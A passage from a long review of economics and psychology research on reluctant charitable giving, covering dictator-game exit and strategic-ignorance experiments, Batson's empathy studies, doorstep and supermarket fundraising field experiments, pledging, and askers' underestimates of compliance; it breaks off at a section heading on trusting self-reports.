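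A dictator who gives up a dollar because she wants the recipient to have $5 should want to know which option gives it to him. But some dictators may have skipped the click out of laziness or impatience, or because people tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than a harmful act. Larson and Capra therefore made looking and not looking equally easy by having dictators open one of two folders. The experimenters could not tell which folder or which payment anyone had taken. About half still chose not to know. When the payoffs were visible, 78% chose B, compared with 22% when they were hidden.

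Those percentages represent 7 of 9 people and 2 of 9 people. The reported p-value of 0.028 is for a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.057, so the replication would be weak evidence by itself.

Larger studies have since confirmed the main result. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty per cent avoided the information, and hiding it reduced altruistic choices by about 16 percentage points. Because the drop was much smaller than the share who avoided the information, many of those people would probably have chosen selfishly anyway. Vu and Molho also report an experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries that found an average drop of 20 points.

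It isn't obvious why ignorance should be any comfort to someone who knows that she chose it. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, answer with a model in which people judge their own characters by what they do. In slightly different notation, a person's utility is

d·(θW − c) − k·I + μ·(image).

Here d is 1 if she does the generous thing and 0 if not, W is the benefit to others, c is what she gives up by doing it, and θ is how much she cares about others. I is 1 if she gets the information and 0 if not, and k is what she gives up to get it. Her image is the value of θ that an observer would infer from what she knew and did, and μ is how much her image matters to her. The observer can be the person herself, looking back.

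Suppose that θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among people who care at all, and that everyone below 0.6 stays ignorant. Ignorance then suggests a θ of about 0.3. Looking and then taking the money anyway suggests a θ of 0, because only completely selfish people do that. Looking and then being generous suggests 0.8, but it costs c. Someone with a θ of 0.5 may prefer to stay ignorant, because that makes her look worse than she is but much better than knowingly hurting someone would.

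The model predicts that ignorance is useful only before the decision. Consistent with this, Grossman and van der Weele found that more people stayed ignorant when they could look before choosing than when they could look only afterwards. If people had wanted the information in order to help, more of them should have looked when they could do so before choosing. Some people were willing to pay to stay ignorant, which laziness can't explain.

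Laziness and inattention explain part of the behaviour. Vu and Molho describe an experiment in which people avoided information about others' payoffs even when their own earnings weren't at stake, so they had no selfishness to excuse. In another experiment, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to ask not to see the information than when they had to ask to see it. Vu and Molho reply that people who seek out the information are more generous than people who receive it automatically, which suggests that those who look want to do right. But the same difference would appear if people who care little about others just don't bother to look. Willingness to pay for ignorance is better evidence that some people use it as an excuse.

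These results seem to conflict with those from the private dictator game, in which almost nobody left when the recipient would never know. If people want to protect their opinion of themselves, we would expect them to leave then too. They probably stayed because leaving doesn't help with guilt. A dictator who takes $9 and goes still knows that she left someone with nothing, whereas a dictator who never looked can tell herself that A may have been better for both of them. Leaving protects people mainly from what the recipient would think, while ignorance protects them mainly from their own judgement. In the 20-country experiment, people more prone to guilt than to shame were more altruistic overall, but their altruism also fell more when the information was hidden. Publishing people's decisions online made almost no difference.

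### People who help when they could leave

The best evidence against the view that people help only reluctantly comes from psychology. Starting in the early 1980s, C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested whether empathy, by which they meant feelings such as sympathy and compassion for a person in need, makes people want to help that person for her own sake. The alternative was that people help to relieve their own discomfort at watching someone suffer. If so, they should help less when they can stop watching instead.

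In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson, Duncan and colleagues had 44 women watch what they believed was live video of a student called Elaine receiving electric shocks. Elaine reacted badly, and the experimenters asked each participant whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. Half of the participants knew that if they refused, they would have to watch all the remaining shocks (difficult escape). The others knew they would not have to watch any more (easy escape). To vary empathy, the experimenters told some participants that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own and others that they were very different.

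When Elaine seemed different from the participants, 64% of them agreed to take her place if escape was difficult, but only 18% if it was easy. When she seemed similar, 82% agreed if escape was difficult and 91% if it was easy. In a second experiment, with 48 women, the experimenters used a placebo pill to influence whether participants interpreted their feelings as distress or as empathy. Among those who felt mainly distress, easy escape reduced helping from 75% to 33%. Among those who felt mainly empathy, 58% helped when escape was difficult and 83% when it was easy.

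Each of these percentages comes from 11 or 12 people. Unlike players in the exit games, Batson's participants could not avoid the request, because they had already heard it. They could only escape the sight of Elaine, so those who said yes might still have been avoiding the guilt or shame of refusing. But the participants who thought Elaine was different from them had heard the same request, and when they could leave easily, only 2 of 11 agreed. The request alone was not enough to make most people help, so it could explain the results only if empathy makes refusing feel worse.

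Batson and his colleagues tested that possibility in later experiments. In *Social Evaluation and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis*, Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) let people decide whether to spend time with a lonely student when nobody would find out if they refused. Empathy still increased helping, which is evidence against shame as the motive. To test for guilt, Batson, Dyck and colleagues (1988) gave people an excuse, such as that most others had refused, in *Five Studies Testing Two New Egoistic Alternatives to the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis*. People low in empathy helped less when they had an excuse, but people high in empathy mostly went on helping, unlike the dictators who took the excuse of not knowing.

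Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed a different selfish explanation in *Empathy-Based Helping* (1987). They argued that empathy for a suffering person makes people sad, and that people help to cheer themselves up. Someone who walks away is still sad, so on this account an easy escape should not reduce helping. In one experiment, they gave some participants money or praise after they had seen the victim suffer but before they could help. Empathic people whose mood improved as a result helped less. In another, they gave participants a placebo and said it would temporarily keep their mood from changing. Empathic people who thought that helping couldn't cheer them up also helped less.

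Critics replied that the money, praise and talk about a drug might have distracted people from the victim and so weakened their empathy. Schroeder, Dovidio and colleagues (1988) ran their own mood-fixing experiment in *Empathic Concern and Helping Behavior*, and empathic people still tended to help. In *Negative-State Relief and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis*, Batson, Batson and colleagues (1989) told some participants that they would soon see something that would cheer them up whether or not they helped. Participants high in empathy helped about as much whether or not they were told this.

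Dovidio, Allen and Schroeder (1990) reported perhaps the neatest test in *Specificity of Empathy-Induced Helping*. A student had two problems, and participants felt empathy about one of them. On Cialdini's account, any good deed should relieve sadness, so participants should have been just as ready to help with the other problem. But empathy increased helping only with the problem that had evoked it.

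Relief of sadness is therefore a poor explanation of most of these results, though it may contribute to some helping. Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that empathy makes people see something of themselves in the other person, so that helping her is not entirely selfless. Batson's group answered with further experiments. Even if Cialdini's argument is right, it doesn't show that empathic helpers were giving in to a request, because they helped when they could have left. Many of the dictators did not help when they had that option.

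Empathic concern also has limits. Batson, O'Quin and colleagues (1983) reported that even people who felt mainly empathy tended to leave when leaving was easy and the shocks were much more painful.

### From the dictator game to ordinary giving

The two bodies of evidence are compatible because the recipients' needs differed. Elaine was in pain that participants could stop, while the dictators' recipients were fellow students who stood to gain only a few dollars. It is therefore unsurprising that concern for the other person explains more of the helping in Elaine's case. Exit experiments with recipients in obvious need would better test how this concern combines with compliance with requests.

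The exit experiments establish that reluctant sharers exist, since people in several cities gave when they had to play and left when they could. It is unclear how common such people are, because even within the laboratory the share who leave varies with the price, the procedure and the recipient's earlier behaviour. Some reluctant sharers may also stay because they would feel guilty about leaving, which would make the count too low.

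The dictator game is also odd because the money is a windfall, and people share less when they have earned it. Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, note that people are also less willing to give when the rules let them take money from the other player. Giving in the usual game may therefore partly reflect participants' guesses about what the experimenters consider normal. These guesses differ, and some of the students Dana and colleagues interviewed thought that one ought to keep all $10.

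There is also little evidence that sharing in the game predicts generosity elsewhere. Lazear and colleagues asked their dictators in Berkeley and Barcelona whether they had donated to charity in the past year, and those who had did not share significantly more than those who hadn't. In a 2025 review, Vu and Molho still listed the link between reluctant altruism in experiments and real-life behaviour as a question for future research. Reluctant giving could be more or less common on the doorstep than in the laboratory. A collector is harder to refuse face to face than an anonymous student, but he is also collecting for sick children, whom the householder may want to help.

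## Field experiments on fundraising

Fundraising experiments lack several oddities of the dictator game because people give their own money to a real charity, and most don't know that anyone is studying them. Researchers can still give some people an easy way to avoid the request, as in the exit games.

### Warning households that a collector is coming

For the experiment behind their model of giving under pressure, DellaVigna and colleagues sent paid collectors, mostly students, to 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. The collectors visited at weekends between April and October 2008, some asking for money for the children's hospital and others for the out-of-state research centre.

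Some households had no notice of the visit. Others found a leaflet on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour in which the collector would come. A third group got the same leaflet with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and collectors did not knock if they saw a tick.

If most donors like giving, both leaflets should lead more of them to answer the door. If most give because of pressure, both should keep people from answering and reduce giving, and the leaflet with a box should have the larger effect. The table shows the changes for both charities combined, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

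| | Share with no notice | Change with leaflet | Change with leaflet and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 40.9% | −3.9 (1.4) | −9.7 (1.9) |
| Gave anything | 6.3% | −0.1 (0.6) | −2.0 (0.8) |
| Gave $10 or less | 4.1% | −0.3 (0.5) | −1.9 (0.8) |
| Gave more than $10 | 2.2% | +0.2 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.5) |

The plain leaflet reduced the share of households that opened the door by about a tenth, and the leaflet with a box reduced it by nearly a quarter. These effects are large given that DellaVigna and colleagues estimate only 34% of households had read the leaflet and remembered it. If so, about 14% of households knew of the visit and would normally have answered the door, and most of those avoided the collector when they only had to tick a box to do so.

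The plain leaflet hardly changed the share who gave. DellaVigna and colleagues think some keen donors made sure they were at home while some reluctant donors avoided the collector, and the two effects cancelled out. But the result would be much the same if the leaflet had mainly kept away people who would have refused. Even by their own estimates, few people went out of their way to meet the collector. For the hospital, keen donors raised the share of doors opened by 0.7 percentage points, while people avoiding the request lowered it by 4.5.

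The box reduced giving by about a third, and almost all of the fall was in gifts of $10 or less, which roughly halved. The model predicts this pattern because it assumes that pressure ends at $10. However, gifts above $10 were so rare that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly half to a rise of nearly half. This makes the finding that larger donors stayed less secure than it looks, and weakens DellaVigna and colleagues' reply to the worry that the leaflet put people off the charity.

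The evidence on giving is also weaker than that on opening the door. Only 1,070 households got the leaflet with a box, and about 55 of them gave. In the raw figures, giving to the hospital was higher with the box (7.9%) than with no notice (6.8%). But DellaVigna and colleagues did not run every condition in every period, and giving fell during the year, so the raw figures partly compare different months. After they adjusted for the collector, the day and the town, the box reduced giving by about two percentage points for each charity. The combined fall is significant at the 5% level, but the fall for each charity alone is not.

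Only one household gave by post or online, sending $25 to the hospital.

### How many donors were glad of the visit

To put a dollar value on avoidance, DellaVigna and colleagues tested how hard people would try to be at home for money. They sent surveyors to another 11,900 households, offering nothing, $5 or $10 for a survey of five or ten minutes. Among households that had received a leaflet, more opened the door when the payment was higher. They compared these responses with those to the charity leaflets to estimate how much people would have paid to avoid a collector.

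They estimate the cost of refusing at $3.75 for the hospital (standard error $0.58) and $1.44 for the research centre (standard error $0.78). The hospital estimate is clearly above zero, but the research centre estimate is only marginally significant. The standard errors are calculated as if the model were correct, so they don't include uncertainty about its assumptions.

DellaVigna and colleagues also estimate that about 75% of households had no altruism towards the charity, with a standard error of 5 percentage points for the hospital and 7 for the research centre. Their measure of altruism includes warm glow, so the estimate implies that these people would get nothing out of giving. The experiment can't really establish this, because in the model someone who likes the hospital a little refuses and avoids the collector exactly as someone indifferent to it would. DellaVigna and colleagues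 acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how liking varies among such people. The 75% comes from the shape of the curve they fitted. A more direct finding is that about 85% of the people who opened the door without advance notice gave nothing.

The visits made households worse off on average because so many people refused and found refusing unpleasant. Counting households where nobody answered as zero, the estimated loss per household was $1.10 for the hospital (standard error $0.15) and $0.44 for the research centre (standard error $0.30). The research centre's visits may therefore have done no net harm. People liked the hospital more, but its visits did more harm because it was harder to refuse.

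These figures leave out the benefit to the charities. After wages, the hospital campaign raised only 24 cents per household, so the hospital would have to do more than $4.50 worth of good with each dollar to make up for the loss. The research centre's campaign didn't cover its collectors' wages.

It is easy to confuse two of the findings about donors. About 75% of the hospital's donors, and 85% of the research centre's, would have given something without any pressure. But only about half of each charity's donors were glad that the collector came. Subtracting one share from the other gives three groups:

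| | Hospital donors | Research centre donors |
|---|---|---|
| Would have given nothing without pressure | 25% | 15% |
| Would have given something, but would rather not have been asked | 23% | 32% |
| Glad to be asked | 52% | 53% |

The gap is due to the middle group, people like the donor with a = 12, who would willingly have given a little but gave more under pressure. A donor's gift is usually good evidence that she likes the charity at all, but much weaker evidence that she welcomed the request. The share who were glad to be asked has a standard error of 4 percentage points for the hospital and 10 for the research centre, and it stays above half in all the alternative versions of the model that the paper reports in detail.

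DellaVigna and colleagues recommend letting people opt out, and suggest that this could benefit charities as well as households. According to the model, an opt-out box would halve the loss to the households the hospital approached, to 56 cents, and slightly increase what the hospital raised. Keen donors would stay and give larger sums, and collectors would waste less time on people who had ticked the box.

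The second half of that claim relies more on the model than on the observed gifts. The box reduced the average gift per household by 30 cents, with a standard error of 17 cents. It also reduced the share of households that gave by two percentage points, although the fall should have been at most about one point if a third of households noticed the leaflet and half of donors would rather not be asked. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment gives a charity little reason to expect more money from offering an opt-out.

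### Silent and spoken requests at a supermarket

A door-to-door collector has already interrupted the household when she asks for money, but shoppers can see a collector in a shop doorway from a distance and decide whether to walk past her. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, used the shop setting to find out what difference it makes when the collector speaks.

The researchers worked with the Salvation Army, whose volunteers ring bells beside red kettles outside American shops before Christmas. For four days in December 2009, they placed bell ringers at one or both of the main entrances to a supermarket near Boston. In the silent condition, the bell ringers avoided eye contact and spoke only to thank donors. In the other condition, they tried to catch each shopper's eye, wished them a merry Christmas and said "please give today". Observers in parked cars counted about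 17,600 entries and exits through the two main doors.

| Bell ringers | Donors per 23 minutes | Donations per 92 minutes | Passings through the first door |
|---|---|---|---|
| One door, silent | 7.4 | $30 | 2,563 |
| Both doors, silent | 12.4 | $63 | 2,508 |
| One door, speaking | 11.5 | $51 | 1,728 |
| Both doors, speaking | 19.0 | $91 | 1,918 |

When a bell ringer stood at one door, asking shoppers aloud to give increased the number of donors by 55% and the amount they gave by 69%. But about a third of the people who would have used that door went elsewhere when she asked, compared with almost nobody when she was silent. The request contained no information about the charity, so learning about its work can't explain the increase in giving.

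The design had serious flaws, which Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge. They realised only after collecting the data that shoppers could use a third door, around the corner by a recycling area, and nobody had counted the people who went through it. When the bell ringer spoke at the first door, the count fell by about 800 passings while traffic at the second door barely changed, so they infer that the missing shoppers used the third.

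There were also only 16 treatment blocks, four for each condition, so a few unusually quiet hours could have produced the same pattern. To check this, Andreoni and colleagues returned in the summer of 2013 and counted shoppers in the same time slots with no bell ringers. Traffic through the main doors differed by at most 127 passings between the sets of slots used for the four conditions, so the timetable alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 800. But the 2013 counts can't show where the shoppers of 2009 went, and the original experiment had no period without bell ringers, so nobody knows how many people used the third door to avoid the silent bell ringers.

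Another weakness is that Trachtman rang the bell at the first door in every condition while overseeing the data collection. She knew the experiment's purpose and may have asked more warmly or insistently than an ordinary volunteer.

Most of the people who avoided the request would probably have refused it. Shoppers could avoid the bell ringer more easily when only one door had one, yet that door had at least as many donors as it did when both doors had bell ringers. The additional people who avoided the request therefore can't have included many donors, unless a similar number of keen donors crossed over from the other door to give. Andreoni and colleagues say they can't separate the would-be donors who avoided the request from the donors who sought it out, but they think both groups were small.

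Even if a third of people avoid a request, few of them may be reluctant donors, because people who wouldn't have given anyway also avoid requests. Laboratory exit experiments don't have this problem when they observe the same people with and without the exit, but neither field experiment could do that.

The supermarket experiment also suggests that refusing can be much less unpleasant than it was on the doorstep. Using the third door meant walking about 70 extra feet, and Andreoni and colleagues value the time at 8 cents. Shoppers who made the detour must have disliked the request by at least that much, but most didn't make it. If refusing had been as unpleasant for everyone as losing $3.75, nearly everyone who saw the bell ringer in time would have walked round. It may be easier to ignore a stranger in a busy doorway than on one's own doorstep, and people probably differ in how much they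 mind refusing, which the main doorstep model doesn't allow for.

### The replication in Alaska

*Fair weather avoidance* (Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar experiment at a superstore in Anchorage. The team included all three researchers from the Boston study, so it wasn't an independent replication, but the design differed considerably. Male students sold $1 pins for a little-known kidney disease charity, the shop had only two doors, and the comparison was with hours when nobody was collecting. Observers counted 7,276 people entering over four days in November 2013.

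On the three days with normal weather, 51.2% of shoppers used the right-hand door when nobody was collecting there, and 46.2% when someone was. After adjusting for day and hour, Trachtman and colleagues estimated the drop at 4.5 percentage points, or 8.9% of the door's usual traffic. This is much smaller than in Boston, where a third of shoppers avoided the spoken request. Trachtman and colleagues suggest that the other door was a less convenient escape. They also counted only people arriving, whereas the Boston study included people leaving.

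On the fourth day, when the temperature was 0°F (−18°C), 50.9% of people used the right-hand door with a collector there and 51.6% without, so there was no clear sign of avoidance. But the collector was there for only one hour that day, and the margin of error on the simple comparison is about five percentage points either way, so people may have avoided him as much as on the other days. It makes sense that people would rather hear a request than walk further in that cold, but the evidence for this is weak. The evidence that people in Anchorage avoid collectors is still good.

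### Pressure or empathy

Andreoni and colleagues agree with DellaVigna and colleagues that many people avoid requests to donate, but they disagree about why. DellaVigna and colleagues, who studied door-to-door fundraising, argue that these people are escaping pressure.

Andreoni and colleagues think that many avoiders are altruists trying to control their own generosity. A spoken request makes people feel empathy, and they then either give more than they had planned or feel guilty about refusing. Someone who foresees this in the car park uses another door. On this account, the request changes what she wants to do, as well as being a burden.

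Andreoni and colleagues' main argument is that the spoken request had a large effect even though the silent bell ringers were hard to miss. Shoppers who wanted to look generous could have done so just as well by giving to a silent bell ringer, so the researchers conclude that the words and eye contact must have worked through emotion.

This argument is stronger against a wish to look generous than against a dislike of looking mean, because a shopper looks meaner walking past someone who has just looked at her and spoken than walking past someone ringing a bell. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of research on what people care about besides money, notes that the pressure in the doorstep model may itself come from concern for social image. Andreoni and colleagues accept that the doorstep model can also explain their results if a spoken request creates more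 pressure than a bell, which seems a reasonable assumption.

They also draw on an earlier laboratory experiment by Andreoni and Rao. Dictators gave much more after exchanging messages with the recipient, and the increase was just as large when they only wrote down what they would say if they were the recipient. An imaginary recipient can't pressure anyone in person, so this result favours empathy. But writing such a message also makes people think about what would be fair, and they may then feel guilty about keeping the money without feeling more empathy for the recipient.

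The evidence about who avoids being asked fits poorly with the empathy account. If avoiders were soft-hearted people who knew they would give too much, many of them should have given when they couldn't easily get away, but most apparently wouldn't have. Andreoni and colleagues can reply that these people were avoiding guilt rather than avoiding giving, but then the two accounts are hard to distinguish, because both describe someone who would say no and feel bad about it.

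The survey visits in Chicago provide some evidence for social pressure. People avoided surveyors as well as collectors, and DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that people disliked refusing a survey as much as losing $6.20, which was more than they disliked refusing either charity. A survey doesn't raise money for sick children, so empathy with people in need can't explain this. People might have felt sorry for the student conducting the survey, or just disliked answering the door, but neither is altruism towards a charity's beneficiaries.

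Neither experiment was designed to separate pressure from empathy. A future experiment could do so by giving some shoppers a badge showing that they had already donated. They would still hear the appeal and meet the collector's eye, but they could walk past without embarrassment. Shoppers who had used the other door to avoid pressure would stop using it, while those who had been avoiding their own empathy would have nearly as much reason to use it as before. This resembles Batson's method of giving people an excuse not to help.

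The Chicago experiment included an unplanned version of this test, because its last wave, in September and October 2008, coincided with the worst of the financial crisis. Giving was much lower than in earlier waves, and the opt-out box reduced it by less. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that the crisis gave people a good excuse for refusing, which made refusal less unpleasant. But people were also worried about money, which would reduce giving from any motive, and the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

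Another test would keep the emotional appeal but remove the person asking. If empathy causes giving and avoidance, a recorded message from a patient, played beside an unattended collecting box, should still increase both. If pressure causes them, the recording should have little effect. Researchers could also measure how much avoiders give at other times. Avoiders who are altruists rationing their generosity should give more over the year than people who walk past collectors and refuse, but avoiders who only dislike refusing would not necessarily give more.

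Until someone runs such tests, pressure is the simpler explanation for most of the avoidance. Empathy more plausibly explains some of the extra giving among people who heard the request, since Batson's experiments show that it can make people help even when they could leave. Those experiments don't show that people expect to feel empathy and take a detour to avoid it.

### Promising to give later

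Now that fewer people carry cash, a householder can get out of a request by promising the collector that she will donate by phone later, and then not doing it. Fosgaard and Soetevent, in *I will donate later!* (2022), point out that such a promise lets people end the conversation with a good image while remaining free not to give.

*Does pledging increase charitable giving?* (2016) is the plan for an experiment on whether firmer promises increase donations. It was written the day before collectors visited homes in three areas of Copenhagen on 6 November 2016. Some people who wanted to give later could simply say so. Collectors asked a second group to name an exact amount, and a third group to also write the amount down and sign the paper.

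Most people did not keep their promise, according to the results in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments. Those who had named an amount were more likely to pay, and the more formal the promise, the closer the payment was to that amount. Many people refused when the collector asked them to name an amount, and they gave significantly less.

These results fit the idea that many people say yes to get rid of the collector, since anyone who wanted the charity to have the money could have sent it with a few taps on a phone. But people also forget or put off small tasks they intend to do, and a burst of empathy would also fade by the evening, so broken promises don't settle whether people agreed because of pressure. People also chose whether to name an amount, so those who did may have been keener to give from the start.

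The study's practical advice is less friendly to householders than an opt-out box. The University of Copenhagen (2022) reported that the biggest difference was between people who gave on the spot and those who made no pledge, and concluded that charities should get donors to transfer the money immediately. Fosgaard defended keeping interested people at the door until they have paid, arguing that charity has always involved social pressure. Following this advice removes useful evidence about what donors value, because a promise kept later with no collector present is better evidence of willing giving than a payment made while the collector waits.

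Offering an opt-out should reduce the pressure to give, but it may also make donors grateful, so that they give more in return. Späth (2023), in *It's me again… Ask avoidance and the dynamics of charitable giving*, considers this possibility for charities that ask the same people repeatedly and might let them opt out of future requests. In the laboratory experiment described in an earlier version of the article, offering the option did not reduce donations, and the analysis suggested that gratitude had increased them. If some Chicago households were similarly grateful for the box on the leaflet, the fall in giving there would understate how much giving had come from pressure.

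### Marginal and habitual giving

The Chicago results cover only one kind of gift, a small sum given to a stranger who turns up uninvited. DellaVigna and colleagues call this marginal giving because it comes on top of whatever a household already gives. Someone who refused the collector, or gave only because of pressure, probably supported other charities during the year, for reasons the experiment did not measure.

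In their own survey, they asked 144 people how much they had given to charity over the past 12 months. With answers capped at $1,000, the averages were $26 at the door, $66 by phone, $115 by post and $295 in other ways, such as through employers or friends. Doorstep gifts therefore made up only about 5% of the total, although people may not remember such sums accurately.

DellaVigna and colleagues think altruism and a desire for status are more likely motives for these other gifts. They expect their findings to apply to other high-pressure appeals, such as telephone campaigns and charity banquets, but much less to letters. These are conjectures, and some of the "other" gifts may involve a lot of pressure, since a colleague with a sponsorship form can be harder to refuse than a stranger. DellaVigna and colleagues also warn against assuming that people who give to a collector have the same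 motives as people who choose a charity for themselves.

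## What helpers and askers report

When a householder avoids a charity collector, we learn that she would rather not meet him, but not why. Psychologists have studied motives more directly by asking helpers and the people they help what they thought and felt. A questionnaire can distinguish motives that lead to the same choice, if people know their own motives and will admit them.

### Askers expect too many refusals

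In *If you need help, just ask*, Flynn and Lake (2008) had people guess how many strangers they would need to approach to get a favour, then go and ask. Some asked to borrow a phone, some asked for help with a questionnaire, and others asked a student to walk with them for at least two blocks towards the campus gym. The askers expected far more refusals than they got.

The size of the error depends on how it is expressed. Flynn and Lake found that askers underestimated the likelihood of a yes by as much as 50%. *Francis Flynn* (2008), a summary from Flynn's business school, Stanford GSB, instead reports that they overestimated the number of people they would have to ask by 50%. Suppose half of all strangers agree, so that getting five favours takes about ten requests. An asker who makes the first error expects to need 20 requests, and one who makes the second expects to need 15. Lake, who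 now publishes as Vanessa Bohns, later reviewed studies in which participants had approached more than 14,000 strangers. Her review, *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (2016), puts the average underestimate at 48%, which would mean expecting to need about 19 requests instead of ten.

Volunteer fundraisers for an American leukaemia charity made the same mistake. They expected to approach 50% more people than they needed to, and underestimated the average donation by $17.

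Flynn and Lake's explanation is that askers overlook how awkward it is to refuse. People who read about a request thought refusing would be harder if they imagined receiving the request than if they imagined making it. Askers also expected more people to fill in a questionnaire if they handed out a flyer than if they asked aloud, and they were wrong whether the questionnaire had one page or ten. Like the result with the speaking bell ringers in Boston, this one is ambiguous, because a spoken question is harder to refuse but also harder to overlook.

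Email removes most of the awkwardness of saying no. In *Ask in Person* (2017), Roghanizad and Bohns found that people who emailed requests to strangers overestimated how many would agree, the opposite of the error people make when asking face to face. Strangers may also distrust such emails, but we would expect this reversal if askers don't realise how much their presence matters.

The clearest case of giving in comes from an experiment in which participants asked strangers to vandalise a library book. *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work* (Bohns and Flynn, 2013) reports that many of the strangers protested but did it anyway, because they felt unable to say no. Askers had again expected fewer to agree. *Why "Yes" Is More Powerful Than "No"* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that strangers were just as likely to deface a book for nothing as for $1, but that askers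 who could offer the dollar predicted how many would agree much more accurately. *For a dollar, would you…?* (Bohns, Newark and Xu) also found that askers underestimated compliance less when they offered money. Askers apparently understood why someone might do them a favour for money, but not why so many would do it for nothing.

### Awkward to refuse, or glad to help

People do favours for nothing partly because they want to help, and Zhao and Epley (2022) argue in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* that askers underestimate this desire too. In six experiments with 2,118 people, they compared how askers thought helpers would feel with how helpers said they felt.

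In one experiment, visitors to a botanical garden could get a free instant photo if they asked a stranger to take it. The askers first predicted how the stranger would react, and the stranger filled in a matching questionnaire afterwards.

A laboratory experiment addressed two weaknesses of this design: askers chose whom to approach, and helpers explained their motives only after helping. Pairs of strangers had five minutes to underline every letter "e" in printed pages, with a $1 bonus for each person who finished. The experimenters randomly gave one person in each pair too many pages and the other too few. The helpers gave their motives after agreeing to take an extra page but before starting on it.

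The table gives the average ratings. The first three rows use a scale from 0 to 10, and the last two a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

| | Garden: askers' prediction | Garden: helpers' report | Laboratory: askers' prediction | Laboratory: helpers' report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to help | 7.5 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Inconvenienced by helping | 3.2 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
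| Uncomfortable to refuse | 6.7 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Helped out of a wish to help | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Helped because of pressure | 0.9 | −1.8 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

In the garden, 74% of askers thought pressure would play some part in the stranger's decision, but only 2% of helpers said it had. The experimenters noticed that askers often sounded apologetic, while the strangers usually said yes at once and smiled.

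The two lines of research agree that askers are too pessimistic, but they disagree about what askers get wrong. If Flynn and Lake are right, askers underestimate how much pressure they put on people. Zhao and Epley found that askers exaggerate the role of pressure in people's decisions to help.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the requests. Taking a photo on a day out takes almost no effort, whereas most people would rather not vandalise a library book. Zhao and Epley limit their conclusion to simple requests that people can easily fulfil, and accept that people may agree to difficult or morally dubious ones more because of pressure. They add that easy requests may be the most common kind in daily life, citing an observational study in eight cultures in which people fulfilled 88% of the requests they received.

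Different requests can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and Epley also reused some of Flynn and Lake's scenarios. When 1,204 people imagined one of six requests, those in the helper's position expected refusing to be more uncomfortable (6.3 out of 10) than those in the asker's position did (5.5), but the phone-borrowing scenario showed no clear difference. In the live experiments, askers did not reliably underestimate the discomfort, and in the first garden experiment they overestimated it. Zhao and Epley also point out that when Roghanizad and Bohns questioned both sides of a live request, askers had not underestimated how hard it was to refuse.

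The evidence that askers underestimate how often people say yes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they do so because they overlook awkwardness. Zhao and Epley's test of the underestimate was weak because it compared askers' and helpers' guesses about how many people would agree, without checking either against how many did. Flynn and Lake's askers made real requests, so their guesses could be compared with the number of people who agreed.

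A high rating for the discomfort of refusing doesn't identify a reluctant helper, because people can dislike refusing and still help for other reasons. The helpers in the laboratory rated this discomfort at 6.2 out of 10, yet on average denied that pressure was why they had agreed. In the doorstep model, too, the keenest donors dislike refusing as much as anyone, yet they are glad of the visit.

### Willing and pressured help

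Psychologists who study motivation call helping autonomous when a person helps because she values or enjoys it, and controlled when she helps because of pressure from other people or from her own conscience. Controlled helping is close to giving in, while autonomous helping covers both altruism and warm glow.

Zhao and Epley build on earlier research, including four studies of this distinction that Netta Weinstein and Richard Ryan published in 2010. In the first, people kept a daily diary of the help they gave and how they felt. The second experimentally varied whether people had a choice about helping. The third paired helpers with recipients to measure the effects on both, and the fourth manipulated the helper's motivation. Autonomous helping was better for helpers, and recipients benefited too.

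The diaries alone could not show that motive affects well-being, because people may feel more willing to help on days when they are already happy. Experiments avoid that problem, but they take away the helper's choice instead of pressuring her to help. She therefore doesn't have to decide whether to refuse, as a householder does when someone asks at the door.

Gebauer and colleagues (2008), in *Pleasure and pressure based prosocial motivation*, studied why people generally help, rather than why they helped on a single occasion. People who said they helped because of pressure tended to have more negative feelings, and were no more satisfied with their lives or themselves. This too is a correlation, and anxious people may just feel more pressure to help. But the study suggests that people will admit to helping reluctantly when a researcher asks about their habits.

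Helping may not make people feel better on average. Rinner, Haller and colleagues questioned 90 couples about their helping and well-being over a week, and found no overall association between the two, even when people helped someone close to them. The average could combine willing helpers who felt better with reluctant ones who felt worse, so this finding doesn't contradict the diary study.

Recipients also care why someone helps them. Weinstein, DeHaan and Ryan (2010), in *Attributing autonomous versus introjected motivation to helpers and the recipient experience*, had people read scenarios that suggested a helper was acting either willingly or out of self-imposed pressure. Readers felt more grateful to the willing helper. When they saw the help as willing, they also tended to feel better about the encounter and think more highly of the helper.

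So motive can matter to the person helped even when the help itself is the same. Someone whose friend drives her to the airport may enjoy the journey less if she thinks he felt obliged. However, the scenarios included clues to the helper's motive. In ordinary life the recipient has to work out the motive herself, and a reluctant helper has good reason to hide his reluctance.

In Zhao and Epley's laboratory study, askers on average underestimated how willing helpers were, even after the helpers had agreed. Their estimate rose only from 6.2 to 6.7, while helpers rated their own willingness at almost 8. After receiving the help, askers still thought it had been twice as inconvenient as helpers said. These averages don't show whether an asker could tell a keen helper from a grudging one.

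People can also make the opposite mistake of taking compliance for sincerity. Bohns and Flynn describe a 1986 experiment in which participants interviewed someone about politics and pressed a button to tell him whether to read out a liberal or a conservative answer. The participants still judged him to be more liberal when he gave more liberal answers, though they had chosen the answers themselves. A program that infers generosity from gifts without accounting for the collector's request makes much the same error.

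### How far to trust the reports

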